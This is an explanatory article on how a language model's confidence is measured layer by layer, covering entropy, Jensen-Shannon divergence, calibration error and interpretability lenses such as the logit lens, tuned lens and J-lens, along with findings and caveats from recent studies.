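# How a language model's confidence changes from layer to layer, and how it responds when the input is perturbed

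## What is a language model's confidence, and how is it measured at each layer?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. In the simplest sense, the model is confident when nearly all the probability falls on one continuation and uncertain when it spreads over hundreds. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers, often several dozen. Researchers can read a provisional prediction from any layer, so they can track how confidence changes through the network and look for the point at which a typo or a paraphrase in the input affects it. Nearly all the published measurements come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, of up to about 30 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may behave differently, and outsiders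 rarely have the access to check.

### From text to a probability

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network looks up a vector for each token in the text (1,600 numbers long in this version). From then on, it keeps one vector for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

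Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. The first half of a layer, attention, moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can pick up something from the subject at its start. The second half, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update as

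$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. A later addition can cancel an earlier one, but no layer replaces the vector outright. The last vector is therefore the original token vector plus the output of every attention and MLP block along the way.

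Three operations turn that last vector into a prediction. A final normalisation rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts it into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes those differences, and so changes the probabilities. For example, doubling the logits behind the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives roughly (0.942, 0.019, 0.019, 0.019), which has the same ranking but is much sharper. Confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, which is one reason the normalisation step matters.

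### Entropy and the effective number of candidates

The usual summary of how spread out a distribution is, and the one that most of the layer-by-layer work uses, is Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first would contribute $0.7 \times 0.357 = 0.250$ and each of the others $0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.230$, for a total entropy of 0.940 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of candidate tokens, which is easier to picture.

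| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 2.56 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain exponentiated entropy as the number of faces on a fair die that would be just as unpredictable. They discard the unlikely tail of each distribution, average the entropy over whole generated texts, and then exponentiate. They use this measure to compare base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with aligned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. Alignment typically cut the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five. The drop could be far larger at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2 in one case. Yang and colleagues suspect that much of this comes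 from stock openings such as "Sure", which limit what is likely to follow. If so, very low entropy at the start of an answer may reflect habitual phrasing more than whether the model has the facts right.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, and not at all on which tokens hold them. The distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) both have an entropy of 0.940 nats, yet they favour different tokens. If a reworded prompt moved a model from one to the other, its answer would change and its entropy would not. Detecting the change takes a measure of distance between distributions, and the common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

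$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) = \sum_i P_i \ln (P_i/M_i)$. In the example the mixture $M$ is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The two tokens that stay at 0.1 contribute nothing, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) = 0.7\ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 - 0.139 = 0.253$. The other distribution's divergence from $M$ is the same by symmetry, so the JSD, which is the average of the two, is 0.253 nats. Unlike KL, JSD doesn't depend on which distribution comes first, and it is always finite. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes that it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.693, with natural logarithms.

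### Other quantities that papers call confidence

The simplest alternative to entropy is the probability of the top token, which is the standard measure for classifiers. Another is the logit margin, the top token's logit minus a rival's. By the softmax formula, this margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so in the running example it is $\ln 7$, or 1.95. Definitions of the rival vary, and Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, subtract the average logit of all the alternatives. They prefer logits to probabilities because the computation stays linear in logits until the final softmax.

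These measures usually move together, but they can disagree. For example, the distributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability. The first is more confident by entropy (1.19 nats against 1.33) but less confident by the log-probability margin between the top two tokens (0 against 0.69), because its top two tokens are tied. A claim that a layer "raises confidence" can therefore be true for one measure and false for another.

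Negative log-likelihood, unlike entropy, can only be computed for an actual text. For each token in the text, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Under the distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is 0.03 nats if the favoured token occurs and 4.61 if any other does, while the entropy is 0.168 nats in either case. The expected negative log-likelihood of tokens sampled from the model equals the entropy. The averages of the two converge over long generated texts, and Yang and colleagues use this to estimate entropy with less computation. They need not match for a text the model didn't generate, where negative log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the text. A model can be very confident at a given position and still assign a low probability to the token that occurs there.

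Verbal confidence is the number or phrase ("73%", "almost certain") that a model produces when prompted to say how sure it is. Many commercial services do not expose token probabilities, so this is often the only measure a user can get. The model also assigns probabilities to the tokens in this report, and these are distinct from the confidence it states. For example, a model might put 0.99 probability on the token "60" while reporting that it is 60% sure. Low output entropy at that position would mean only that the report is predictable.

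### Calibration

Whether any of these numbers deserves belief is a question of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. To measure departures from this ideal, they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

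$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second, and because the formula takes absolute values the two errors add up.

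A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The same model could report 0.71 for every question and match its overall accuracy of 71%, but its scores would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong. Papers therefore often also report a measure of discrimination, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance level). Unless it is converted to a probability, entropy in nats can be tested only for discrimination, because a value of 0.94 nats does not predict how often the model will be right.

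The different kinds of confidence diverge in practice. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several of them in 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability on the chosen answer letter, rescaled over the four options, had the best calibration. Agreement among ten sampled answers came next, then hedging phrases, which the researchers converted to probabilities using human readers' judgements. Stated percentages came last, and tended to be multiples of five. Asking for a hedged answer also made the letter probabilities less well calibrated. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 under the plain prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to express its confidence in words.

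The ranking changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters write freely. Average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 of hedging phrases, and both were very poorly calibrated. They explain that token probability in free text tracks fluency. This seems right, and it applies to entropy as well, because a model may be certain of a fact and still have many ways to begin the sentence. Instruction tuning generally made the internal measures better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of the verbal measures.

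Kumaran and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer tokens together explained only 10% of the variance in verbal confidence on trivia questions. The two signals still predicted correctness about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for average log-probability and 0.71 for verbal confidence. Each seems to carry information that the other lacks, so finding where a network sets its output entropy is not enough to show where it sets the confidence it reports.

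### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

All of these quantities describe the end of the network. The method that extends them to earlier layers comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by a pseudonymous author, who called it the logit lens. The idea is to take the residual stream after some middle layer and apply the model's own final steps to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

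$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens formula from the additive structure of the network. The last residual-stream vector is $h_\ell$ plus the updates from all later layers. Setting those updates to zero gives the logit lens, which needs no training and no change to the model.

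The post applied the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. One set of plots showed the top token at each layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the top token then settled towards the final output. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the middle layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" for several layers before it settled on a comma (the correct word was "billion"). A second set of plots tracked the rank of the final top token at each layer, and in most cases it was already near the top by the middle of the network. A third set plotted the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. After a single layer, the distribution already resembled the output more than the input, and it then converged mostly smoothly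 to the final distribution.

Even that small sample had exceptions. When a sentence about the word "plasma" plainly called for repeating the word, GPT-2 correctly repeated it, but "plasma" became its top prediction only in the very last layers.

Nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Layers that only add to a shared vector are unlikely to change its coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons don't guarantee that the lens will work, and it fails on several other model families.

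Barez and colleagues write the formula without the normalisation, as do Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) in *Fragile Reasoning*, a study of how small rewordings disrupt answers to maths problems. Leaving it out may have little effect on which token ranks first, but it can change the entropy a great deal, because a longer vector produces larger logits and, as in the doubling example above, a sharper distribution. Entropy values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers handled normalisation in the same way.

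The 2020 plots showed top tokens, ranks and divergences, but not entropy. The entropy trajectory is the sequence of values of $H(p_\ell)$ across the layers. If a three-layer model with a four-token vocabulary produced the three distributions in the table above in order, its trajectory would be 1.386, 0.940, 0.168. In the large GPT-2, a trajectory has 48 values for each token position, each between 0 and $\ln 50{,}257$, or 10.8 nats. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence an entropy profile. It uses entropy because vocabulary tokens have no natural order, so a mean or variance over them would be meaningless, while entropy doesn't depend on their order. It also compares entropy with the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability at each layer, in four Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Changes in that number from one layer to the next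 had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy.

Confidence can stay flat across layers even when the leading token changes, which is why JSD was needed earlier. Han and colleagues therefore run the original and the reworded problem through the same model and compute the JSD between the two lens distributions at every layer. This shows where the two runs diverge, even when both are equally confident.

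## How far can a prediction read from a middle layer be trusted?

The logit lens returns a probability distribution for any vector, even one that does not encode a prediction. The model never computes that distribution, because its later layers work on the vector directly. An entropy of 6 nats at layer 10 might therefore mean that the model has not yet narrowed its prediction, or only that the final unembedding decodes layer-10 vectors poorly. Researchers have built several other lenses to distinguish these cases. The lenses agree in the last few layers but often disagree in earlier ones.

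### Coordinates that shift between layers

Training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers need not use the same coordinates. Belrose and colleagues measured how the vectors change between layers in Pythia 12B, an open-weight model. They computed a covariance matrix at each layer, which describes how the components of the vectors vary together. The matrices differed more when the layers were further apart. Two "rogue" dimensions that appeared at layer 4 had so much variance that they dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

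In some model families, this drift makes the logit lens nearly useless. On a sample text, it produced no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Low entropy in such a layer would show confidence about the token the model had just read, so it would not measure confidence about the next token.

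The lens's output can be biased even when it is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens distribution and the model's final distribution over many positions in a text sample, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. This bias would be zero if the lens gave each token the same average probability as the model does. For GPT-Neo 2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. Belrose and colleagues argue that a sequence of predictions with this bias can't represent beliefs that respond to evidence, because a rational forecaster's beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction. Some of the change in entropy from layer to layer may come from this bias shrinking.

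### What normalisation does to entropy

Like some formulas noted earlier, those in Ali and colleagues' paper and in *HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) omit the final normalisation. This is probably shorthand, because both papers also leave it out when writing the model's final output, even though the Llama and Qwen models they studied do normalise there. Ali and colleagues also built on the TransformerLens software library, so their equation may not record every step. Readers would need to check a paper's code to confirm which calculation it used.

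*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies the normalisation layer that corresponds to the place where the vector was read, rather than the final one. Each normalisation layer has its own learned weights, so the two give different logits.

Many recent models use a form called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each component by a learned weight $g_i$:

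$$\mathrm{Norm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j h_j^2}}.$$

The length of $h$ therefore has no effect on the result. The table shows the entropy when only the length of the vector behind the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is changed.

| Length of the vector | Entropy without normalisation (nats) | Entropy with normalisation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Original | 0.94 | 0.94 |
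| Double | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, so an unnormalised lens would tend to show confidence rising even if nothing else about the vectors changed, and that rise would mean little. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) trains transformers while gradually replacing their normalisation layers with fixed rescalings. Its analysis finds that final normalisation removes any direct incentive to lengthen the last vector. Without final normalisation, training keeps making the logits larger, because a model that is usually right can lower its loss by making more extreme predictions.

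Normalisation can also make entropy misleading. If two rogue dimensions account for most of a vector's length, dividing by that length shrinks the other dimensions, and the entropy may then depend mostly on how the unembedding weights those two. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by a model, applies a lens to individual components, taking the entropy of each layer's attention output and MLP output as well as that of the residual stream. A normalising lens scales a weak contribution up to the size of a strong one, so low entropy in a component's output does not show that the component influenced the prediction much.

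All this applies to models that normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself, as most current language models do. The simple lens fails on some older designs, which normalise the stream after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela, adapts the method by setting all later attention and MLP outputs to zero while keeping the later normalisations.

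### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first widely used repair. They reasoned that the logit lens sets all later updates to zero, although the average update may be far from zero. They therefore added a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ at each layer, and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to correct for the change of coordinates:

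$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens distribution on ordinary text. Training starts from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

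On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, was lower at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. The translators also worked on related models. Those trained on LLaMA 13B did almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as those trained on Vicuna.

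A trained map's prediction might reflect patterns it learned from the model's usual behaviour instead of what the model has computed so far. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens to match the model's own output instead of the true next word, so that learning facts the model lacks would not reduce the lens's training loss. But learning to predict what the later layers will do does reduce that loss. Suppose a layer-10 vector represents Mars, and the later layers reliably turn it into the answer "red". A linear map could learn that association and output "red" with low entropy at layer 10, before the model has computed the colour.

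*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$. Because that constant is the same for every input, the better predictions in those layers show nothing about how the model was handling a particular prompt.

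Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test of the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the running model. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model also uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already reached the lens's prediction at that layer.

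Trajectories can also contain information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models of 7 to 11 billion parameters whether an image contained a certain object. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No" across the layers. The probes recovered many details of the image that the question had not mentioned, such as the object's material. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a probe measures what information is available, not whether the model uses it.

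### Decoding with the model's own later layers

HyperLens needs no training. Lu and colleagues take the vector after some layer, skip the layers that would normally come next, and run it through the last $m$ layers of the same model. If $f_k$ is the $k$th of $N$ layers, the readout with the final normalisation written in is

$$p_\ell^{(m)} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(f_N \circ \cdots \circ f_{N-m+1}(h_\ell))\bigr).$$

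Setting $m = 0$ gives the logit lens. Setting $m = 1$ gives a fix that nostalgebraist tried on GPT-Neo in 2021. Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful.

Lu and colleagues measure confidence as the probability of the top few tokens, averaged over a generated text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the confidence curves for easy and hard coding tasks were indistinguishable with $m = 0$ and still overlapped with $m = 1$. They separated clearly with $m = 5$, and confidence stayed low for longer on the hard tasks. The researchers summarise each curve by adding up one minus the confidence over the later layers, which gave 1.78 for the easy tasks and 3.05 for the hard ones. Harder tasks consistently gave larger totals across eight datasets and eight models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Simple fine-tuning could reduce the total on the tasks it covered while making the answers worse, which Lu and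 colleagues call "blind confidence".

They also offer a proof that a deeper decoder raises confidence. For a text of $T$ tokens, moving from $m$ to $m+1$ increases average confidence with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{T\gamma^2}{2b^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \mu - \tfrac{\beta}{2}R^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the smallest average push that a late layer's update gives towards the output token, $R$ bounds the size of an update, $\beta$ bounds how quickly the direction of greatest gain can change, and $b$ bounds the variation between tokens. The argument works only if $\gamma$ is positive. It also assumes that a late layer pushes towards the output token even when its input comes from a much earlier layer, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

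The extra confidence may therefore come from the last layers and not from the vector under study. Lu and colleagues warn that too large an $m$ drives every curve to near-certainty. If a researcher chooses $m$ because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, they need to confirm the separation on other tasks.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect. Imagine nudging one component of a middle-layer vector very slightly and recording how every component of the last-layer vectors shifts, at that position and at all later ones. Doing so for each component in turn fills a table of sensitivities, the Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

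$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains why the J-lens should anticipate less of the model's later computation than the tuned lens. The tuned lens learns whatever tends to accompany a concept by the last layer, including results the model hasn't computed yet. The J-lens measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that further computation.

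Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required the model to work out a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked that word higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, and by a large margin over the logit lens on prompts involving typos. The tuned lens ranked it lowest. On questions that needed several steps, removing J-lens directions disturbed the output about twice as much as removing directions from the other lenses.

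The order reversed when the task was to match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since they built the J-lens to show what a vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. That design also makes J-lens entropy a poor measure of uncertainty about the next token. In the first third of the network, J-lens readouts were mostly noise.

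The review reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 text samples. The results on typos and multilingual prompts replicated. Swapping one concept for another weakly shifted what the model reported in the expected direction. The multi-step factual result looked positive at first, but directly swapping in the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the effect may have come from the similarity between pairs such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the reviewer thinks could be due to a mistake or a weaker model. The reviewer endorses the method overall but expects many false positives.

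An amateur attempt to replicate the J-lens results on two small GPT-2 models (124 and 355 million parameters) failed. The J-lens ranked the model's top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text made little difference in the smaller model. These results are less damaging because next-token agreement is also where the J-lens did worst on Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which its design should favour. It is still unclear whether the J-lens works on small models.

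### Directions that steer a model without showing in a lens

All these lenses translate a vector into words, so they may miss any information that doesn't translate. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) looks for such cases using function vectors. Each function vector is a model's average residual-stream vector over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average over 15 prompts without them. Adding this difference to the residual stream on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

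The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals, past tenses and first letters. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten predictions in more than 10% of cases.

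| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

In 10 cases, steering worked but the lens did not find the answer. These outnumbered the cases where the lens found the answer and steering failed, which Nadaf had expected to be more common. The widest gap was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where accuracy was 96.0% for steering and 4.7% for the lens. For capitals in the base Llama, the figures were 88.0% and 5.6%. Decoding the function vectors themselves mostly gave meaningless word fragments, even when steering accuracy was above 90%. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions to carry out a computation and do not encode its answer.

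The size of these gaps should be treated with some caution. The 5.6% for capitals came from layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit lens gives the model's output. The unsteered model therefore rarely had the correct first token among its top ten, which is surprising for capitals in a model of this size. The steering test was easier to pass, because it counted an answer that appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens. The main lens test also used the unsteered model, but when Nadaf repeated it after steering, the score for capitals in the base Llama was still only 7.8%. In Mistral, steering sometimes made the answer readable with the lens, and the score for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

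Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens left 13 of 14 gaps open (the paper doesn't explain why it counts 14 here and 10 in its main table). It could only rescale and shift each component separately, so unlike the full tuned lens, it could not correct a rotation of the coordinates. A small neural network trained to read the answer from the vectors succeeded in five of the 10 original cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it raised the score from 8.1% to 91.2%. No decoder found the answer in the other five cases. So at least some of the missing information was present in a form the unembedding can't read. If a typo changed that kind of information, the lens distributions for the original and altered prompts could stay identical for many layers even though the two runs were already heading towards different answers.

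### Checks to require before believing a trajectory

A fall in entropy is more credible when a second lens that works differently also shows it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens. In the first third of the network, the top tokens of any two lenses almost never matched, while in the last few layers they nearly always did. A fall in entropy in the last few layers will therefore probably show up under another lens too, but an early one may not.

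A trajectory also needs a baseline that lacks the information the trajectory is supposed to reveal. Nadaf trained a copy of each neural-network decoder on randomly shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the real decoders put the correct answer in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, while the shuffled copies did so 88% to 99% of the time. There are so few common colours that a decoder can score well without using the input. For an entropy trajectory, a comparable baseline would be the curve for scrambled text, or for random vectors of the same length. If this curve has the same shape as the original, the shape probably comes from the lens or the architecture and is weak evidence about the prompt.

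Simpler methods make useful baselines too. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories from Pythia 12B to detect malicious instructions hidden in prompts, with near-perfect results on five of nine tasks. A standard outlier test on the vectors of a single middle layer was perfect on the same five. The trajectories carried the signal, but reading every layer had no advantage over reading one on those tasks.

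The most demanding check is a causal test of whether changing the middle-layer vector moves the lens's prediction and the model's final output in the same direction, as it should if the lens tracks something the model uses. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that mattered most to each lens with the corresponding part from a different text, then compared the changes in the lens distribution and the final distribution. The two changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Where they don't match, a rise or fall in lens entropy is weak evidence that the model's own confidence has changed.

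## How does entropy change from the first layer to the last?

Studies mostly agree that entropy falls in the late layers, but they disagree about whether it starts high, which seems to depend on the model, the input and the lens. A common summary is that it starts high and falls late, because the early layers leave many tokens possible and the last layers settle on one. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, call this pattern universal after comparing Qwen and Llama models. They found that entropy fell gradually in Qwen but abruptly in the last three layers of Llama.

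Ali and colleagues compared the logit-lens entropy of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt and averaged each layer's entropy over 32 generated tokens. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually, roughly as it is commonly described. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long, high plateau and fell only at the end.

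### The low start in Llama models

Normalisation may explain why the two papers' results for Llama differ. Tan and colleagues include the final normalisation in their formula for the model's output but not in their formula for the middle layers. If their code also omits it there, the high entropy they report in early layers is little evidence of what the vectors encode, because an unnormalised lens tends to show high entropy in those layers regardless. The sample code in Ali and colleagues' paper applies the normalisation.

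In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the normalisation to six open-weight models of 7 to 21 billion parameters, two of them Llama models. Entropy again rose before it fell. Hu computed entropy over only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer, which caps it at $\ln 256$, or about 5.5 nats, so the heights of these curves can't be compared with those of the others.

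The low starting entropy could still come from the lens, which may be returning the input token, as it does in some other models. This seems most likely in models that use the same matrix for input embeddings and the unembedding. But GPT-2 also shares the matrix, and its entropy starts high, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) compares two lenses and gives more reason for doubt. In early layers, the top tokens were mostly rare under the logit lens but mostly very common under the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first in more than 75% of cases after one layer, compared with 33% at the output. Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend. Based on the token frequencies Gupta and colleagues report, a lens that predicted tokens purely by how common they are would have an entropy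 of more than 4 nats, so Llama's entropy would probably start high under the tuned lens. This evidence is indirect because they tracked top tokens, not entropy.

Gupta and colleagues interpret these common tokens as the model's early statistical guesses. To check whether the lens was biased towards common words, they retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, which makes a training bias less likely. But if a lens can extract almost no information from a vector, its best prediction is the model's average output, which also favours common words. High entropy in early layers under the tuned lens may therefore show only that early vectors contain little the lens can use.

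Entropy in the early layers can also differ between positions in the same model. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) studies a 12-layer GPT-2 fine-tuned to reason partly in "latent thoughts", where the model's own last-layer vector is used as the next input in place of a word. At ordinary reasoning positions, logit-lens entropy started high and had dropped by layers 8 to 9. At the latent positions it was low in every layer, probably because those inputs have already been through the whole network and are close to the form that the unembedding can decode. But in a two-layer model trained from scratch, the latent positions had higher entropy than the ordinary ones.

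### Expansion and pruning

Ali and colleagues' method, Entropy-Lens, focuses on the change in entropy at each layer:

$$\Delta H_\ell = H(p_\ell) - H(p_{\ell-1}).$$

A rise in entropy can be interpreted as expansion, where more tokens become candidates for the next position, and a fall as pruning. The candidates are the fewest tokens that cover 60% of the probability. For example, the distribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has three candidates and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has one. Going from the first to the second prunes two candidates and lowers the entropy from 1.386 to 0.940 nats. Going on to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) lowers it to 0.168 nats without removing any candidates, so entropy and the number of candidates don't always change together.

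In practice they usually did, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four Llama and Gemma models. The interpretation also requires neighbouring layers to share many of their candidates. Otherwise, a fall in entropy could mean that a layer had replaced one list with a shorter, unrelated one. Ali and colleagues found that the overlap was consistently high. But the only prompt they give for these checks is a question about whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year, so it is unclear how much the correlations vary with the text.

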